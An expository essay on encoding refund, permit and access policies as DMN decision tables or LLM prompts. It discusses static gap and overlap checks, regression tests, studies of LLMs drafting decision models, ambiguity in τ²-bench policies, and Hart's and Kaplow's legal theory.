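Software can find some writing mistakes without running a single case. Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, treat each row of a table as a rectangle. In a table with two numeric columns, the columns are the axes of a graph, and a row covers the area where both its conditions hold. Further columns add dimensions. Several kinds of fault then become visible:

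- A gap is an area that no row covers.
- An overlap is an area that two or more rows cover, which the Unique hit policy forbids. The loan table in the course study had one.
- A contradiction is an overlap between rows with different outcomes, which the Any hit policy forbids.
- An unreachable row never decides a case, because a row with higher priority covers everything it covers.

Unreachable rows are easy to create under the First hit policy. If someone adds a holiday extension below a table's final catch-all refusal, the extension never applies. Calvanese and colleagues use a definition that compares rows in pairs, so it misses a row for days 10 to 20 placed below rows for days 0 to 14 and 14 to 30, which cover it together but not individually.

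Calvanese and colleagues tested their gap and overlap checks on tables with about 500 to 1,500 rows and three to seven columns, after planting errors in a tenth of the rows. The slowest check took 31 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. A person has to read the resulting report, so its length matters too. For one 499-row table, their method listed 131 sets of overlapping rows, while a method designed to imitate a commercial tool listed 1,226, many of them repeats.

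### A gap check on the refund table

Suppose someone deletes row 3 of the refund table, which gives store credit for opened items after day 14. Software can find the hole in three steps:

1. It collects the limits in the day column, 14 and 30, which divide the days into three bands.
2. For each band, it lists the rows that apply.
3. Within each band, it checks whether those rows cover both values of "Item opened".

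| Days since purchase | Unopened | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| `[0..14]` | Row 1 | Row 1 |
| `(14..30]` | Row 2 | No row |
| `> 30` | Row 4 | Row 4 |

The software reports one missing rule, with the conditions `(14..30]` and `true`. It cannot supply the outcome, because nothing in the remaining rows implies store credit. According to the manual for a Sparx Systems modelling tool, a gap may be harmless if the table has a default output. But a default can also hide a mistake. If the refund table's default were "refusal", the customer with the headphones would get nothing, and the engine would report no problem.

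The result also depends on how the author defines the columns. Unless the author restricts the day column to allowed values such as `>= 0`, the software will report that no row covers negative days. The original table has the same gap, which matters if a wrong date in the order record produces day −1. DMN numbers can have fractions, so writing `[0..14]` and `[15..30]` leaves a gap between 14 and 15. This gap is harmless while the shop counts whole days, but not if the software starts counting hours.

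Experts also leave gaps. *GPT-3 for Decision Logic Modeling* (Goossens, Vandevelde and colleagues, 2023) introduces decision tables with an example that classifies people by body mass index. One pair of rows covers `[25..30)` and the last row covers `> 30`, so someone with an index of exactly 30 matches no row.

An LLM can review a prose policy for such faults, but less reliably. *Hybrid AI Patterns* reports a test in which static checks, which run no cases, found every structural fault planted in sets of rules. LLMs reviewing code and prompts with 64 rules found an unreachable rule only two or three times out of ten.

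A regression test runs a stored set of cases after every change and compares the outcomes with the expected ones. For the refund table, ten cases cover both sides of every limit: days 0, 14, 15, 30 and 31, each with an opened and an unopened item. A shop can test a prompt this way too, but an LLM that passes a case once may fail it the next time. Software can also compare the old table with the new one and list every combination of inputs whose outcome has changed, which nobody can do for two versions of a prompt.

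Static checks can show that a table is incoherent, but not that it states the wrong rules. The table with 13 in place of 14 and a table with the outcomes of rows 2 and 3 swapped both pass every static check, because their rows still cover every combination exactly once. A regression test would catch either mistake, but only if someone had worked out the expected outcomes from the policy rather than the table. Neither kind of check would reveal that the shop forgot about faulty goods.

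### How well LLMs translate policies into decision models

Writing tables by hand is slow, so researchers have asked LLMs to draft them. Early results were poor. In 2023, Goossens and colleagues gave GPT-3 six descriptions of at most 225 words and ran each 12 times. GPT-3 chose the right outcome column in 65 of the 72 runs and the right input columns in 49, but produced a fully correct table in only three.

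*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) describes a much harder test on real government rules. The Omgevingsloket is a Dutch government website where people check whether they need a permit for activities that affect the environment. Graus collected 95 of the DMN models behind it and the articles of law each one implements. Fifty of the models determine which legal regime, such as a permit or a duty to notify the authorities, applies to an activity. The other 45 check whether a permit application or notification meets the submission requirements.

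GPT-5.1 had to write each model from the legal text, with one finished model as an example. Some prompts added labels marking the actors, actions, objects and recipients in the text. Others added the interface, meaning the list of inputs and possible outputs. Five runs of four prompts for each of the 95 models gave 1,900 drafts. Graus first scored how closely the structure of each draft resembled the experts' version, with higher scores for a closer match:

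| Contents of the prompt | Which regime applies | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 0.315 | 0.356 |
| Legal text and labels | 0.320 | 0.430 |
| Legal text and interface | 0.433 | 0.549 |
| All three | 0.432 | 0.551 |

The interface helped far more than the labels did. Graus concludes that legal experts should specify the inputs and outcomes, an LLM should draft the logic, and the experts should then check it. That division of work is sensible, but the scores overstate the evidence for it. The structural score compares the arrangement of inputs, decisions and outputs, and the interface already gives the LLM the correct number of inputs. The interface also came from the finished model, so it was exactly right. An expert starting from the law could not guarantee that.

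Graus then ran only the drafts written with the interface, because the others defined their own inputs, which did not match those in the experts' models. The study therefore doesn't show whether an interface makes the decisions more accurate. For the 58 models with few enough input combinations to test them all, the drafts gave the same outcome as the experts' version on an average of 51% of inputs, or 53% with the labels added. In the best of five runs with the labels, 19 of the 58 matched on every input and 29 matched on at least 90%. An office without a finished model to compare against would need its own test cases to know which run was best.

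A draft can score a 90% match and still be useless. One of the Dutch models determines whether the owner of a wind turbine must notify the authorities. The duty applies only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, is outside the North Sea and does not belong to a wind farm of three or more. These four yes-or-no conditions have 16 combinations of answers, and the duty applies to only one of them. A draft that never imposed the duty would match 15 of the 16, or 94%, but it would be wrong for every owner who must notify.

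The experts' models also cause some of the mismatches. Of the 24 tested models that choose a regime, 17 contain a placeholder input that is always false, which nobody could infer from the law. Without those 17, the average match for this type rose from 43% to 57%.

A reviewer cannot tell from a draft's appearance whether it gives the right outcomes. The LLM's draft for checking submissions about wind turbine noise had a similarity of 0.85 to the experts' version, but gave the right outcome on only 30% of inputs. Its draft about alarm systems had two decisions where the experts had nine, yet gave the right outcome every time. The experts' models contain many steps that pass a value along unchanged, and the LLM left most of them out. An organisation that uses those steps to record the stages of an application might want to restore them.

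Graus tested only one LLM, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and newer LLMs might do better. Rewriting the legal text in shorter sentences might also help. For the models that choose a regime, similarity was 0.56 where the text had the shortest sentences and 0.22 where it had the longest.

LLMs are better at extracting rules than at working out how they depend on each other. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built BREX, a benchmark of 409 business documents in which experts had marked up 2,855 rules, and described it in *Business as Rulesual*. They scored 13 LLMs by F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the LLM found. Average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 for extracting the parts of each rule, and from 0.43 to 0.76 for identifying dependencies between rules, such as which one applies after a given answer. In a decision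 table, a mistake about dependencies could put an exception below the rule it should override.

Yang and colleagues conclude that LLMs extract rules much better if they first rewrite the document as pseudo-code, but their averages hardly support this, since pseudo-code scored 0.882 and the baseline prompt 0.879. A high score also doesn't guarantee a usable rule. In one example, a bank supports 39 currencies, but the reference answer lists only the five that the document names.

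### Who writes the tests

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) presents a tool that turns sentences about access rights into Rego, one of the languages for action gates. The tool also generates the tests that check its output. It rejected 96 of 485 statements as unclear, and another 18 produced code that did not compile, which left 371 policies. Of those, 305 (63% of the original statements) passed a test with a request that the policy should allow.

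In a second test, 367 of the 371 correctly refused a request. This is weak evidence that they are correct, because the code refuses anything it does not explicitly permit, so a policy that refused everything would also pass.

The larger problem is that the tests and the code come from the same reading of the sentence. If the LLM takes "nurses may read prescriptions" to mean that nurses may change them, the test will check that nurses can change prescriptions, and the wrong code will pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failed tests to the test generator and plan to separate it from the code generator.

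*Hybrid AI Patterns* uses independent tests instead. An LLM drafted a rule from the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt", and software ran it on six cases that the LLM could not see. All five attempts ended with a rule that passed, two of them after one correction. In a larger set of drafts, LLMs repaired 8 of 15 faulty rules within two attempts when the error message only described the error, and 14 of 15 when it named the fix. These rules were very short, however. The Cedar rules that LLMs generated from the 88-rule medical policy ran without trouble but were stricter than the policy in several places.

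### When the policy text allows two answers

Some policies have no single correct translation. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for places in the τ²-bench policies where a competent agent could justify more than one action. Cao asked four questions about each clause:

- Does it cover the situation at all?
- Does it deal with borderline cases?
- Is it clear how it combines with other clauses?
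- Does it rely on something unstated?

This turned up 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Five of them affected seven of the 50 airline tasks, and none affected a retail task. Three LLMs succeeded in 37% of runs on those seven tasks, compared with 51% on the other airline tasks. GPT-5 had the largest gap, succeeding in 32% of runs on the affected tasks and 65% on the others. The gap for each of the other two LLMs was about five points.

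Cao's figures imply that agents failed 305 airline runs, 53 of them on the seven affected tasks, so ambiguous text explains at most 17% of the failures. The true share is probably much lower. If those tasks had been as hard as the rest, the agents would still have failed about 41 of the 53 runs, leaving only 12 for the ambiguity to explain. Most of the agents' failures on this benchmark therefore need another explanation, though this conclusion rests on only seven tasks and one researcher's judgment of which readings were defensible.

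The policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" but lets every customer change cabin, so it's unclear whether a customer can upgrade to economy and then change the flight. When the benchmark's maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed this workaround in one task and refused it in another, without changing the policy. A decision table would have forced a choice, because its author would have needed a column for either the current cabin or the cabin at booking. But an author who didn't notice the ambiguity could pick one by accident, and the engine would then enforce that choice.

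Similarly, the policy in the retail tasks lets agents modify an order only once but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. The tools reject any further change once an order's status has changed, so the agents never had to interpret the clause.

### No vehicles in the park

One more sentence would fix the basic economy clause, but some words remain uncertain however carefully someone drafts the rule. The standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a public park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart described general words as having a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases.

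In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are partly unsettled until an unforeseen case arises. A council that bans vehicles to preserve peace and quiet has not yet decided how much quiet it would give up for a child's electric car.

Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that a rule's purpose matters even in cases that seem clear. He imagined residents who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but the ban on vehicles was hardly meant for memorials. A table with the column "Is it a vehicle?" would exclude the truck and still pass every static check.

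Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide most of it in advance when they write a rule, while a judge decides it after the event when applying a standard. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules save effort overall when similar cases occur often.

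The 14-day limit in the refund policy is a rule, and "reasonable condition" is a standard. LLMs make standards much cheaper to apply, which weakens Kaplow's cost argument for rules, but they don't make it easier for a customer to predict how a standard will be applied.

### Three ways to handle a vague condition

Suppose the shop wants to replace "Item opened" with the test it cares about, which is whether it can resell the item as new.

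The shop can refine the rule, for example by defining "sellable as new" as "inner seal unbroken". Decisions will then be as consistent as the shop's readings of the seal, and an auditor can check each one against a photograph. However, the definition will be wrong for some goods. A kettle may have no inner seal, and a sealed box may have been crushed. The shop can add rows for these, but each new definition will have its own borderline cases.

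It can keep the standard and have an LLM judge that one condition inside the table:

| U | Days since purchase | Sellable as new? (judged by LLM) | Refund outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[0..14]` | `-` | "full refund" |
| 2 | `(14..30]` | "yes" | "full refund" |
| 3 | `(14..30]` | "no" | "store credit" |
| 4 | `(14..30]` | "unclear" | "refer to staff" |
| 5 | `> 30` | `-` | "refusal" |

The LLM may give different answers about two identical scratches, but this can affect the outcome only from day 15 to day 30. Gap and overlap checks still work on the table, because the column has three allowed values. An auditor can see the question, the answer and the customer's words, but not why the LLM answered as it did. The auditor can also have staff answer the same question for a sample of returns and measure how often they agree with the LLM.

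This design helps less when the judged condition contains most of the dispute, as it did in the Dutch bankruptcy case.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* warns against merging "unclear" with other kinds of missing answer. The shop can automatically retry an LLM call that failed or returned a reply in the wrong format, but it has to ask the customer for a fact that nobody recorded.

When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, rules and an LLM can each be given a veto. *Hybrid AI Patterns* cites a hackathon project that used fixed checks and a small LLM to decide whether to pay invoices. Of 300 synthetic invoices that should not have been paid, the LLM alone paid 178 and the checks alone paid 89. When either could stop a payment, the system paid none, though it held back 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the LLM alone. The design is probably less reliable than this perfect score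 suggests, because 29 of 600 bad invoices got through in an earlier blind test, before the team added more checks.

The shop's remaining option is to send unclear cases to a person. Staff can ask questions, inspect the item and recognise a case that the policy's author never imagined. They are not necessarily more consistent than an LLM, since the people who annotated τ²-bench conversations often disagreed about compliance. But their decisions are easier to audit because a named person is responsible and can explain them. The cost depends on how many cases are unclear, but the logistics firm's results show that giving them to an LLM instead can lower accuracy.

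These options work well in sequence. Staff decide the unclear cases and record their reasons, and when a reason keeps recurring, the shop turns it into a new row. The vague part of the policy then shrinks to the unusual cases.

### The cost of upkeep

Editing a prompt looks much cheaper than editing a table. Suppose the shop decides to give a full refund for faulty goods at any time. In the prompt, that takes one sentence. The original four-row table needs a new column:

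| U | Days since purchase | Item opened | Faulty | Refund outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[0..14]` | `-` | `false` | "full refund" |
| 2 | `(14..30]` | `false` | `false` | "full refund" |
| 3 | `(14..30]` | `true` | `false` | "store credit" |
| 4 | `> 30` | `-` | `false` | "refusal" |
| 5 | `-` | `-` | `true` | "full refund" |

The change affects every row. The LLM that reads customers' messages must also extract a new value, and every stored test case must include one.

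However, the extra work catches mistakes. If the author forgets the `false` in row 4, a broken item on day 31 matches both "refusal" and "full refund", and the software reports the overlap. In the prompt, the new sentence would likewise contradict "After day 30 the shop refuses". An LLM would probably apply the exception, but nobody would know until customers started returning broken goods. A fair comparison of effort therefore has to include retesting the prompt after each edit.

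No published study appears to directly compare the effort each approach takes. The closest evidence comes from IBM. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared file format for specifying what an LLM may and may not include in its replies. Six people, including legal experts and AI scientists, reviewed 102 draft policies in this format. After discussion, they cut the set to 80, mostly because of duplicates. Looking for overlaps and conflicts took them so long that the researchers built a tool to help.

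That tool compares the topics and wording of policies, and experts have to verify its results. It cannot prove that two policies don't conflict, because each constraint in the format is an ordinary sentence. Fixed fields made the policies easier to organise and discuss, but without formal conditions the policies could not be checked the way a decision table can.

The people maintaining the policies also did not work the way the format's designers had planned. Technical staff used the version control system, while the lawyers sent comments by chat or raised them in meetings. In a second trial, three legal experts who wrote a policy from scratch found the format easy to understand, but copied the file into Word to edit it and track changes. Both groups largely ignored the fields meant for software, including the one for the policy version. An organisation that wants the version in its decision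 records should have software fill it in.
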